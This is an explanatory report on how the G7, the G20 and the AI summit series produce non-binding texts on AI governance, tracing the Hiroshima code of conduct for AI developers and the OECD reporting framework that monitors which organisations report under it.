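# Multilateral summits on AI governance and the countries outside them

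## What are AI summit processes, and what can they decide?

AI summit processes are the meetings at which national leaders and ministers settle common positions on artificial intelligence, together with the months of negotiation before each one. The main ones are those of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies; those of the G20, which also includes large emerging economies; and a series of summits on AI alone, which the British government began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They produce texts, from statements of principle to detailed codes for AI companies, but cannot pass laws. Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning commitments that carry political weight but no legal obligation.

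### The groups and their members

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. It began with six countries at Rambouillet in 1975, after the first oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. Russia belonged from 1998 until the others excluded it over Crimea in 2014. The seven economies made up about 45 percent of world output in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* France hosts the 2026 summit, and its Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025) describes the group as having "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members".

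The G20's members are nineteen countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. The countries include China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and Saudi Arabia. The group started in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bankers, and leaders have met since the financial crisis of 2008. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G20 Do?* explains that the G20, too, has no headquarters or staff and decides by consensus.

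In practice, G20 consensus means the consent of the members that attend. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in South Africa, and the other members adopted a leaders' declaration anyway. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. G20 Presidency* takes this as proof that a state cannot veto a declaration by staying away. The United States is the host for 2026, and its invitation list for the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December leaves out South Africa, a member, and adds Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). The G20 has no charter that fixes members' rights, so South Africa has no body to appeal to.

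The AI summit series has no formal members, and each host government decides whom to invite. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government (2023). Later summits were held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and the next will be in Geneva. Companies, academics and campaigners also attend, but only governments endorse the final declarations (Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

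A court or a regulator would need a treaty to create it, and in many countries parliament would have to approve that treaty. The governments in these groups have preferred to do without. The French Foreign Ministry presents the informality as an advantage, since a few leaders in a room can speak frankly. The cost is that each state carries out what it promised only as far as its own politics allow. The reluctance extends well beyond the small groups: when the whole United Nations took up AI at its Summit of the Future in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new institution, writes the legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*

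### Who does the work

One country holds the presidency for a year. It proposes the agenda, pays for and chairs the meetings, and decides which outsiders to invite. Each leader appoints a sherpa, a personal representative who negotiates the summit's texts in advance so the leaders have only the hardest points left to settle. Below the sherpas, ministers for particular subjects hold their own meetings, and officials meet in working groups.

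The scale of a summit process varies with the host. France planned seven ministerial tracks for its 2026 G7 presidency, one of them digital, along with almost sixty working groups and thirteen "engagement groups" for civil society. The digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, seventeen days before the leaders gathered at Evian, and issued their own declaration, which the G7 Research Group lists in *G7/8 Digital Ministers Meetings* (2026). The leaders also delegated work, asking their finance ministers and central bank governors to keep discussing the risks and opportunities of AI in the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026).

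The G20 has two channels, one for finance ministries and central banks and one for sherpas. The previous, current and next hosts work together as a "troika" to keep some continuity, but this does little to constrain a determined host. In *America Welcomes a New G20*, US Secretary of State Rubio (2025) announced four working groups and three themes for 2026, whereas earlier presidencies had run dozens of ministerial meetings and technical groups.

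The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris with 38 member countries, does much of the technical work on AI. Unlike the groups it serves, it is based on a treaty and has permanent staff. It drafts texts that other forums adopt. It hosts the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that was separate until it merged into the OECD's work in July 2024. The partnership had 46 member countries by February 2026, according to the OECD. The OECD also collects data on what governments do. According to its *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, governments had themselves reported more than 1,000 AI policy initiatives from over 70 jurisdictions by May 2023. That count doesn't show how many of the policies would have existed without the OECD.

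### Declarations, chair's statements, codes and treaties

Summit texts differ in whose agreement they need and in what happens when someone breaks them, even though their format and wording are similar.

| Text | Who must agree | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Every participating government | Criticism, but no legal claim |
| Chair's statement | The presidency alone | Nothing for the other governments, which promised nothing |
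| Code of conduct | The governments that write it, then each company that takes it up | Bad publicity, unless a law or contract repeats the promise |
| Treaty | Each state that joins | A violation of international law; the treaty's own terms settle whether a court or committee can act |

The Bletchley summit produced both of the first two kinds. In the declaration, governments agreed to study the risks of advanced AI together and to build policies in response. The UK government also issued, on its own authority, the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which records bolder ideas. Several participants suggested putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing in due course. There was also a proposal that governments might, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. Attending the summit did not mean that a government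 accepted either idea, so anyone who reads a chair's summary as a joint position will overestimate how much the participants agreed.

Hosts also use a chair's text when agreement fails. *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026) contrasts the nine joint statements of 2026 with the previous year's summit in Canada, where the host resorted to a chair's summary after President Trump left early. This slightly overstates the difference, because the French Foreign Ministry's account of the Canadian summit includes several joint texts on narrower subjects, one of them a leaders' statement on AI and prosperity. It seems that a group can fail to agree on broader world affairs and still agree on AI, at least on helping small businesses to use it.

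Codes of conduct are addressed to companies. Governments wrote the G7's Hiroshima code of 2023, for example, for AI developers to follow voluntarily. In Seoul in May 2024, companies instead made their own promises, in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. But defining those thresholds is part of what they promised to work on, and no regulator enforces the pledge.

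The treaty closest to these summit processes is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and the United States, Canada and Japan helped draft the convention. Natorski recounts that the negotiators excluded observers from the most sensitive stage at the request of the United States, which did not want states' positions made public.

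The OECD could in principle also bind its members. Its Council can adopt Decisions, which are legally binding on every member that does not abstain, or Recommendations, which are not legally binding. It chose a Recommendation for AI. Governments that adhere to a Recommendation make a political commitment to it, and the other adherents expect them to do their best to carry it out.

### How soft law takes effect

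A non-binding text can still change what people do, most clearly when a legislature copies it. The OECD's Privacy Guidelines, which are also non-binding, underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia, as the OECD noted when it announced its AI principles (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence*, 2019).

Technical standards are a slower route. A principle such as "robustness" gives an engineer nothing to measure until a standards body supplies a test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems in its guide to managing AI risk. In procurement, a ministry can make adherence to a code a condition of buying software, and can then sue a supplier that ignores the code for breach of contract.

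Company policy can change before a summit decides anything. In the week before the Bletchley summit, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all published safety policies. The timing suggests the summit gave them a deadline, though we can't tell from it what they would have published otherwise. Once a policy is public, employees, journalists and customers can compare it with what the company does.

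Reputation matters to states too. When Saudi Arabia joined the OECD's AI Recommendation, Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) presented this as good for the kingdom's standing. But joining requires little of a government, and failing to keep its commitments puts its reputation at risk only if outsiders can find out.

### The OECD AI Principles, from text to statute

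The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is the best example of a non-binding text that ended up in binding law. In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to convene a group of experts. More than fifty experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned their paper into a draft, which the OECD Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted on 22 May 2019. A government representative told Natorski in an anonymous interview that the chairman had steered the debates towards a text the United States could accept.

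Forty-two countries initially signed up to the Recommendation. It contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also contains five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and retraining for workers.

A month later, at their summit in Osaka, the G20 leaders "welcomed" a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD's text. This was weaker than a promise to apply the principles, but it meant that China, Russia and India, which are not OECD members, supported ideas that OECD members had negotiated.

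On 8 November 2023, the OECD Council revised its definition of an AI system to a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The Council added "content" to the examples of outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, and it allowed for implicit as well as explicit objectives. Two days later, IAPP's *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023) relayed a press report that the new wording would inform the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal. The OECD (2024) recorded in a review of the Recommendation's first five years that both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention had adopted the updated definition.

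In a law about AI, that definition largely determines which products the rules cover, so a phrase from a non-binding text now helps determine who has legal duties in the European Union. The EU took only the definition from that text and wrote the duties and penalties itself. Many of its member states also sit on the OECD Council, and the revision came while they were negotiating the Act, so influence may well have run in both directions.

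### Frontier models, safety and deployment

The Bletchley governments defined the "frontier" of AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models at the time, along with some narrow systems that could cause comparable harm. Because the definition depends on the date, a model at the frontier in November 2023 is far behind it in 2026. The Evian leaders used the term "frontier artificial intelligence models" without defining it.

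Safety has a broad meaning and a narrower one. In the OECD text, a safe system functions appropriately in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions, without posing "unreasonable" risks, and people can override it, repair it or shut it down. The word "unreasonable" implies that some risk is acceptable, but the text does not specify how much. The Bletchley summit focused more narrowly on deliberate misuse of the most capable models, for example in cyberattacks or biotechnology, and on loss of control over models that do not act as people intend.

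"Deployment" is the most ambiguous of these terms. In the OECD's AI system lifecycle, it is the step of making a system available for use, after testing and before day-to-day operation. The ministers in Seoul used it that way when they agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for the "development and deployment" of frontier AI. But the Bletchley Declaration also describes AI as already "deployed" in housing, health and justice, meaning that its use has spread through society. A government can want hospitals to take up existing tools quickly and still want a developer to hold back a new model. Where the difference matters, "release" is the better word for the first sense and "adoption" for the second.

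### Few or many, fast or careful

All of these processes face a tension between small membership and broad consent. Seven governments can agree on more, and sooner, than sixty can, but citizens of the countries left out will live with the same technology, under texts that their representatives had little or no part in writing. In 2024 the United Nations estimated that only the seven G7 states were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred states were party to none. Chesterman, who worked on the UN report, repeats this finding.

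The other tension is between caution and speed. Requiring tests before release may delay a useful medicine or lose an industry to a less demanding neighbour, but without them a government may learn of a danger only after millions of people have the model. In the Bletchley declaration, governments warned of "catastrophic" harm and also called for regulation that was "pro-innovation and proportionate". Bertuzzi and colleagues report that at Evian in June 2026, the leaders held a working lunch with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other technology companies to discuss how to ensure the uptake of AI while limiting its risks.

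## How does a subject reach the agenda and become an agreed text?

Whether leaders discuss AI in a given year depends mostly on the host. Boehm (2019), who was Canada's sherpa for the 2018 summit at Charlevoix, describes the process in *The value of the G7*. The host leader picks a few themes and decides how many ministerial meetings to hold, and the sherpa advises on which projects from earlier years to continue. The themes usually have a domestic side. Justin Trudeau chose economic growth and the future of work for 2018, and AI joined the agenda because it was expected to change people's jobs.

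### A year of drafting

A host can keep a subject off the agenda by not proposing it, and sometimes does so because it expects another member to refuse. Before the Evian summit, France dropped the subjects on which the United States would not engage or would probably take a position the others could not accept. Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) lists climate change and broad governance of digital technology among them. Because nobody drafted text on these subjects, outsiders can't tell how strongly the United States would have objected.

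The sherpas meet several times to fill in the agenda, while their deputies and the working groups draft text. In 2019 there were about 34 negotiating groups, on matters from foreign investment to food security. The G7 takes no votes, so any member can hold up a sentence by recording a reservation or proposing other words. Bloomberg's *G-7 nations tussle over bid to phase out coal power by 2030* (2023) describes this happening in drafts for an April 2023 meeting of energy and environment ministers. Britain wanted a 2030 deadline for ending coal power without carbon capture, and France agreed. The United States, Japan and the European Union recorded reservations. Germany offered "ideally by 2030" or "in the 2030s", and Japan, the host, suggested repeating a looser promise from the year before. Old wording is a convenient fallback because every member has already accepted it.

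G7 ministers also agree their own texts by consensus, so one member can block them. The others can still state a position without that member if they are willing to make the disagreement public. In 2018 the finance ministers of the other six members and the EU condemned American steel and aluminium tariffs.

A negotiator's consent may not hold if more senior officials have not approved it. In Policy Magazine's *Former G7 Sherpa Peter Boehm's Kananaskis De-Brief*, Boehm recalls that the American team in 2018 evidently lacked high-level approval on some themes. At the summit itself, a dispute over one of them, the "rules-based international order", almost prevented agreement on the communiqué, the long general text.

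Canada wanted to protect its main initiatives from a communiqué "whose ultimate fate was unknown", Boehm writes. Before the summit, its team finalized seven statements on single subjects, including one on AI, as documents separate from the communiqué and subject only to the leaders' approval. It left the communiqué until last and had a chair's statement ready in case the talks failed. After an all-night session, the leaders agreed on a communiqué, with a split on climate change. Trump, who had left early, then withdrew his support for it, Global News reports.

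When Canada hosted again in 2025, it did not attempt a traditional communiqué, according to American University's *Key Takeaways from the 2025 G7 Summit* (2025). The members also failed to agree on a joint statement about Ukraine because the United States resisted. In 2026, France also used separate texts instead of a general communiqué. With separate texts, a disagreement over climate cannot delay a text on AI. But without a general communiqué, the host has no obvious place to mention last year's subjects, so these probably drop out more easily.

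After the summit, the work goes to ministers, central banks and organisations such as the OECD. A government that dislikes an agreed sentence can then leave the work undone or wait for the next host, without having to object to the sentence.

### Generative AI in 2023

The Hiroshima AI Process shows how far a subject can progress in one year. The G7's digital ministers discussed responsible AI when they met on 29 and 30 April 2023. Three weeks later, at the Hiroshima summit, the leaders told ministers to set up a working group for "discussions on generative AI by the end of this year". They suggested copyright, transparency and disinformation as topics and did not mention a code for companies. RTÉ's *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI* describes the pressure on them: ChatGPT had become a public sensation, OpenAI's chief executive had told the US Senate that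 week that regulation was essential, and members of the European Parliament had just taken a first step towards rules for such systems.

The OECD sent the G7 members a questionnaire, wrote up the responses in July and August, and published the results as *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The governments' shared concerns included disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness and safety. Also in July, the White House published voluntary commitments by AI companies, covering information sharing and the marking of AI-generated content.

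On 7 September the digital ministers met online and, without a new instruction from the leaders, expanded their task from holding discussions to planning guidance for companies. Their statement (G7, 2023) listed ten possible principles for developers, including ones on information sharing and watermarking, and promised a code of conduct. The overlap with the White House commitments suggests that the American text served as a model, though the ministers did not name it.

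The European Commission published the next version, with eleven principles, on 13 October as *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, and gave the public one week to comment. Several passages had changed by the time the leaders endorsed the final version on 30 October. The G7 published it as *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*.

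| Subject | 7 September | 13 October | 30 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks for research to address | Societal, environmental and safety | Societal, safety and security | Same as 13 October |
| Marking AI-generated content | Watermarking or other techniques | "Reliable" ways to authenticate content and trace its origin | The same, but only "where technically feasible" |
| Training data | No principle yet | "Data input controls and audits" | "Data input measures", plus protections for personal data and intellectual property |

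The late changes to the last two principles resemble industry's requests. SIIA (2023), an American trade association for software and information companies, wrote to the US government on 24 October that no existing technology could reliably identify AI-generated text. It also wanted the principle on data to refer companies to existing copyright law while courts were still deciding what that law allowed. The final text includes the phrase about technical feasibility, tells organisations to "comply with applicable legal frameworks", and no longer mentions audits in the heading.

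Civil society achieved less. In *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, Davies proposed on behalf of the organisation Connected by Data that developers should involve affected communities in overseeing AI. He also asked for a firm commitment to share information, where the draft said only "work towards". The final text contains neither. The consulting firm EY (2023) recommended independent certification for the riskiest systems, but the final text leaves this out and keeps only a promise, already in the draft, that governments would develop proposals for monitoring.

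These comparisons don't prove that the letter from the trade association SIIA changed anything. It arrived six days before publication, and the governments may already have had the same doubts. SIIA had also argued against independent outside testing as the default, but the final text still recommends such testing without limiting it to high-risk uses. Some edits made the text stronger, such as one that added evaluation reports to the information developers should share. The Commission had told respondents only that their answers would inform the EU's position in the talks, so even a persuasive answer could influence just one of the parties.

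Some of the final bargaining took place between individual governments. Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023) reported that the members agreed on the code during a visit by Germany's digital minister to the United States. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 leaders welcomed the principles and the code together. Their statement mentioned the summit, and they may have been hurrying to finish before it. The principles still contain a promise to write the code, although the leaders published both on the same day.

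On 1 December the G7 digital ministers completed the policy framework that the leaders had requested. It combined the OECD report, the principles, the code and a set of joint projects. The ministers also extended the principles from developers to everyone who works with or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth principle on responsible use and digital literacy. They left Italy, the next host, a work plan to win support from more governments, persuade companies to commit to the code, and find a way to monitor whether those companies applied it.

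### The engagement groups

Outsiders can also contribute through the standing engagement groups, each of which represents one constituency: Business 7, Labour 7, Women 7, Youth 7, Civil 7, and Think 7 for think tanks. The groups take no part in the negotiations, but they agree on recommendations and give them to the host's sherpa. At the end of May 2025, about two weeks before the Kananaskis summit, Boehm told Van Dusen (2025), in *Former Sherpa Peter Boehm on the Kananaskis G7*, that all the groups had met and submitted their recommendations. In 2018 Canada had gone further and included consultation in every ministerial and sherpa meeting.

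Business makes the clearest claim to have influenced a leaders' text on AI. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce's *Alignment of G7 Joint Statements with B7 Recommendations* (2025) compares Business 7's proposals with the leaders' June 2025 statement on AI. Business 7 wanted governments to use more AI and to help smaller companies adopt it. The leaders announced a public-sector challenge and a roadmap for companies. But the Chamber's table includes only commitments that matched a recommendation, so it doesn't show what share of the recommendations succeeded. Business 7 had also framed its public-sector proposal around an existing G7 toolkit on the same subject, so it may have been telling governments to continue something they already intended to do.

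In the *T7 Canada Communiqué* (2025), think tanks described AI governance as central to economic sovereignty, security and rights, while the G7 leaders wrote mainly about adoption. Proposals seem to do best when they fit the host's theme, which makes it hard to tell whether think tanks persuaded governments or already agreed with them. A test would have to follow every proposal, including the failures, through successive drafts, but governments rarely publish those.

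Companies can also take part in other ways. Amazon Web Services helped to organise a lunch discussion on AI adoption and infrastructure alongside the digital ministers' meeting in Montreal in December 2025. The political scientist Kirton (2025) wrote *G7 AI Governance* for the occasion.

### When the presidency passes on

A new G7 host does not have to keep the previous host's themes. In 2023 Japan's AI theme was safeguards for generative AI, and in 2024 Italy's was putting the Hiroshima code into practice. Canada shifted the theme in 2025 to economic growth through wider use of AI. France devoted the 2026 leaders' declaration on digital matters to protecting children online.

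Monitoring of the code is the best example of a project that survived changes of G7 presidency. Under Italy's presidency, the digital ministers committed to it in a declaration at Trento on 15 March 2024, and their working group then asked the OECD to design a mechanism, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The leaders welcomed the work at their Apulia summit in June. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports that the G7 finished the reporting framework in December and the OECD launched it on 7 February 2025, under Canada's presidency. By then the project no longer depended on the host's support, because the OECD's staff ran it and Japan continued to promote the code through a supporters' group of governments.

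Canada's projects also continued, but below the level of the leaders. Federica Marconi's *From commitments to coordination*, in *G7 France: The Évian Summit*, finds continuity between Canada's programme for AI in government and small business and France's digital track in 2026. However, according to Kirton's *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (2026), the Évian leaders neither advanced nor reaffirmed the Kananaskis commitments on AI, an omission that did not require any member to vote a subject down.

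Timing also affects whether a subject gets an agreed text. At Evian, the leaders issued a statement on an Ebola outbreak that had become an international emergency a month earlier, on 17 May. On 12 June, three days before the summit, the United States restricted access to Anthropic's leading models. The leaders discussed AI with company chiefs, but their only digital declaration was the one on children, a subject President Macron had put on the agenda months earlier. Three days is very little time for nine parties to negotiate a text, and the United States, which has the strongest AI companies, may not have wanted one. It takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will choose the next themes.

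### Counting commitments

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counts the promises of future action in the leaders' texts. The totals below and the digital figure for Evian come from Kirton. The earlier digital figures, which include quantum technology, come from Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*.

| Summit | All commitments | Digital commitments | Digital share |
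|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima 2023 | 698 | 37 | 5% |
| Apulia 2024 | 469 | 33 | 7% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | 150 | 70 | 47% |
| Evian 2026 | 172 | 10 | 6% |

Much of the 2025 jump in the digital share of commitments comes from a fall in the total. The number of digital commitments roughly doubled, but Canada's short, separate statements also cut the total by two thirds. If Kananaskis had produced as many commitments as Apulia, the digital share would have been 15 percent. Scott's word counts show a similar effect. The leaders wrote 3,927 words on digital matters in 2023 and 2,157 in 2025, yet the digital share of all words rose from 13 to 43 percent.

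Digital commitments fell at Evian by either measure. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) attributes the fall largely to the high number of commitments overall and to attention to other crises. The high overall number can't account for much, since the total rose by only 22 while digital commitments fell by 60. Bitter also writes that the digital share had grown at every summit since 2009, but the group's own data contradict this. At Charlevoix in 2018, AI alone accounted for 23 commitments, or 7 percent of the total, a larger share than all digital subjects had at Hiroshima.

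Such counts are a fair but inexact guide to what leaders chose to write about, though a sudden drop from 70 to 10 is hard to attribute to counting alone. Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026), in *G7 compliance from Kananaskis to Évian amid shifting priorities*, give 653 commitments for Hiroshima, 45 fewer than Kirton, although all three belong to the same research group. The counts also depend on how commitments are classified. Kirton's ten digital commitments at Evian all come from the declaration on children. The leaders also asked finance ministers to keep discussing the risks of AI, but that request is in a statement on growth, which he counts as macroeconomics.

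The counts are weakest as a measure of importance. A promise to discuss something and a promise to pay for it each add one to the total, although Kirton separately marks the more ambitious commitments. The 37 commitments counted for Hiroshima also exclude the code of conduct, because the leaders issued it five months after the summit.

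## What does the G7's Hiroshima code ask of AI developers, and what have they reported?

The Hiroshima guiding principles and code of conduct, which the G7 leaders welcomed in October 2023, share the same eleven headings. The principles give a short statement under each heading, and the code adds practical detail for organisations that build "the most advanced AI systems", such as the large models behind chatbots. A twelfth principle, added later, has no matching action in the code, although action 9, like that principle, mentions digital literacy.

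The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" for use "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The G7 leaders called on developers to commit to the code. Companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups can endorse it.

### The eleven actions

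| Action | What developers should do | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Test systems internally and with independent outsiders, especially before release, and reduce the risks they find | Which tests to run, and what result would stop a release |
| 2. Monitoring after release | Watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and act on them | Whether to reward outsiders who report flaws |
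| 3. Transparency reports | Publish test results, limitations and social effects for each significant new release | Which releases are significant |
| 4. Incident reporting | Work towards sharing information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with other developers, governments and the public | What counts as an incident, whom to tell and how soon |
| 5. Governance | Adopt and disclose risk management policies, and train staff in them | Who is responsible for which risk |
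| 6. Security | Protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and have a programme to detect insider threats | How much protection the risks call for |
| 7. Content labelling | Help users identify AI-generated content, for example with watermarks | Whether a method is technically feasible |
| 8. Safety research | Invest in research and tools that reduce risks | How much to spend |
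| 9. Global challenges | Give priority to AI for problems such as climate change, health and education | Which problems to work on |
| 10. Standards | Help to develop international technical standards | Whether adopting a given standard is appropriate |
| 11. Data | Manage data quality, and protect personal data and intellectual property | Which measures to take, beyond obeying the law |

Under Action 1 of the code, developers should test their systems in secure environments and at several points in a system's life. One method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers should also keep records of datasets, processes and decisions so that others can trace them later.

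The code lists seven kinds of risk for the tests to consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- dangers to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democracy and human rights, such as disinformation
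- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity

This list is broad for 2023 and covers both everyday and catastrophic harms without ranking them. A developer could focus almost entirely on one kind of harm and still claim to follow the code.

### Firm and loose wording

The code usually uses the word "should" for developers. "Must" occurs only once, in a sentence about states' obligations under human rights law. The code also uses "commit", which is stronger than "should" but rarer. Developers who adopt the code commit to paying attention to the seven kinds of risk, working with others to reduce them, having a process for managing security vulnerabilities, and investing in safety research. However, they need to pay attention to the listed risks only "as appropriate".

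The code uses its weakest wording, "are encouraged", for keeping records of reported incidents, telling users that they are dealing with an AI system, managing the quality of training data and respecting copyright. On data, it uses "should" only for complying with the law, which developers already had to do.

The code comes closest to a prohibition in its introduction, which says organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights. The code doesn't define "substantial" or give a test result at which a developer should hold a model back. Companies promised to set such thresholds themselves in Seoul seven months later.

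Some of the code's softer requests are easier to check than its firmer ones. Developers "commit" to investing in safety research, but almost any sum would count. The code says only that they "should" publish a transparency report for each significant release, but anyone can see whether a report exists and includes red-teaming results. Security is harder for outsiders to judge. The code describes precautions in some detail, including limits on which employees can reach unreleased model weights, but a company that published its own precautions in full would help attackers.

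### How the Reporting Framework works

The OECD's Reporting Framework for monitoring the code is a public questionnaire about what an organisation does to manage the risks of AI. The first version had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, in seven sections:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and information security
3. publishing reports on AI systems
4. internal governance and the handling of incidents
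5. authenticating and labelling content
6. research on safety and on risks to society
7. human and global interests, such as education and development

The sections of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* don't correspond one to one with the code's actions. The first section, for example, draws on actions 1, 4, 6 and 10.

Organisations that develop advanced AI and those that only use it may answer the questionnaire. In the first round, they had to be based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or another country that had signed up to the OECD's AI Recommendation. The OECD publishes each report in full under the organisation's name. Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire also get a listing under the "HAIP Brand" (short for Hiroshima AI Process).

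The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that staff confirm only that an organisation is based in an eligible place, has answered every question and has provided working links. The organisation itself attests that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD can ask for supporting material that it won't publish, but it does not assess the substance of a report or check whether the answers are true. It also warns readers that a listing does not endorse an organisation's practices or certify that it complies with the code.

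An organisation can lose its listing if it gave false information, acted against its own report, or let more than a year pass without submitting a new one. A missed deadline is easy to spot, but the rules don't make anyone responsible for looking for false answers. Those would probably have to be discovered by an employee, a journalist or a disappointed customer.

### Version 2.0

The OECD (2026) launched a new version of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May, the day before the G7 digital ministers met there. It had tested the changes with organisations from seven countries. The new version keeps the seven sections, but several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. It also distinguishes between organisations that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that use the results, so each can focus on the questions relevant to its work. New questions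 cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, often by operating other software.

The OECD's main stated reason for version 2.0 was to bring in more small and medium-sized enterprises, which had to work hard to decide what to write in the first version. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mainly from two American organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reported that respondents didn't know whether to describe the whole organisation or a particular AI system. Some didn't know whether to answer as a developer or as a user. In January 2026 the study recommended separate guidance for different roles and a mix of structured and open questions. Version 2.0 contains both changes, although the OECD had also been collecting complaints from respondents and may have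 reached the same conclusions independently.

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that tick boxes also let readers see how many organisations report a practice, as well as how each carries it out. But ticking a box takes even less effort than writing a vague paragraph, so the written explanations matter more in the new version, at least for a reader who wants to know whether a practice has any substance.

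### Who answered

Nineteen organisations were in the first publication, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* dates to April 2025, and six more reported by the end of that year. On 2 October 2026 the OECD published 31 reports under version 2.0. Four more followed by 19 November. The OECD's public list gives each organisation's country:

| Country | First publication, April 2025 | Version 2.0, 2 October 2026 |
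|---|---|---|
| Japan | 7 | 7 |
| United States | 6 | 6 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 |
| France | 0 | 9 |
| Other countries | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 31 |

France and Canada account for the whole net increase. No French organisation had reported in 2025, but nine did in the year France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. This suggests that recruitment by the host government or its industry matters a good deal. It is unclear whether the French companies will report again under an American presidency. Japan's total stayed at seven, as SoftBank and the AI company Preferred Networks dropped out while Hitachi and the health technology company Ubie joined. No organisation based in the United Kingdom or Italy, both G7 members, appears in either column.

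Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft reported in both rounds. Google reported in 2025 and is probably the sixth American organisation in the 2026 figure. Cohere, a Canadian model developer, joined in 2026. Amazon reported in October 2025 and pledged to complete the new version, but had no new report on the list by 19 November 2026. Mistral AI, France's leading model developer, made the same pledge but had never reported. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI did not report in either round and are not on the list of pledges.

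Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing. They seem to have been ineligible under the first round's rules, because China belongs to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership on AI and has not signed up to the OECD Recommendation. The reports therefore cover several of the strongest American developers but hardly any of the companies that release powerful models for anyone to download.

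More than fifty organisations had pledged by the end of May 2026 to use version 2.0, and about twenty of them had reported by 19 November. Ten of the October reports came from organisations that had made no public pledge, including Anthropic and the Japanese telecommunications group NTT. More of the organisations that pledged may still report, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and will include those that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis.

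Many respondents are very different from the developers for whom the G7 wrote the code. They include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Their reports may help similar organisations that are starting to use AI. Because the count includes such respondents, its rise from 19 to 31 is evidence of wider participation, but not that more frontier developers apply the code.

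### What the analyses found

The OECD analysed the first twenty reports in September 2025. Many organisations described increasingly sophisticated methods, such as attacking their own models and using AI tools to study how a model behaves. The OECD (2025) found that larger technology companies seemed more advanced, particularly in assessing risks to society as a whole. But the analysis relies on companies' own accounts, and larger companies have more staff to write them, which may explain some of the difference.

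Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, and also drew on interviews and a survey with 110 responses. They found the reports hard to compare. Thirteen described practices across the whole organisation, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Eight took mainly the perspective of an AI developer, six mainly that of an AI user, and the rest combined the two or took another approach.

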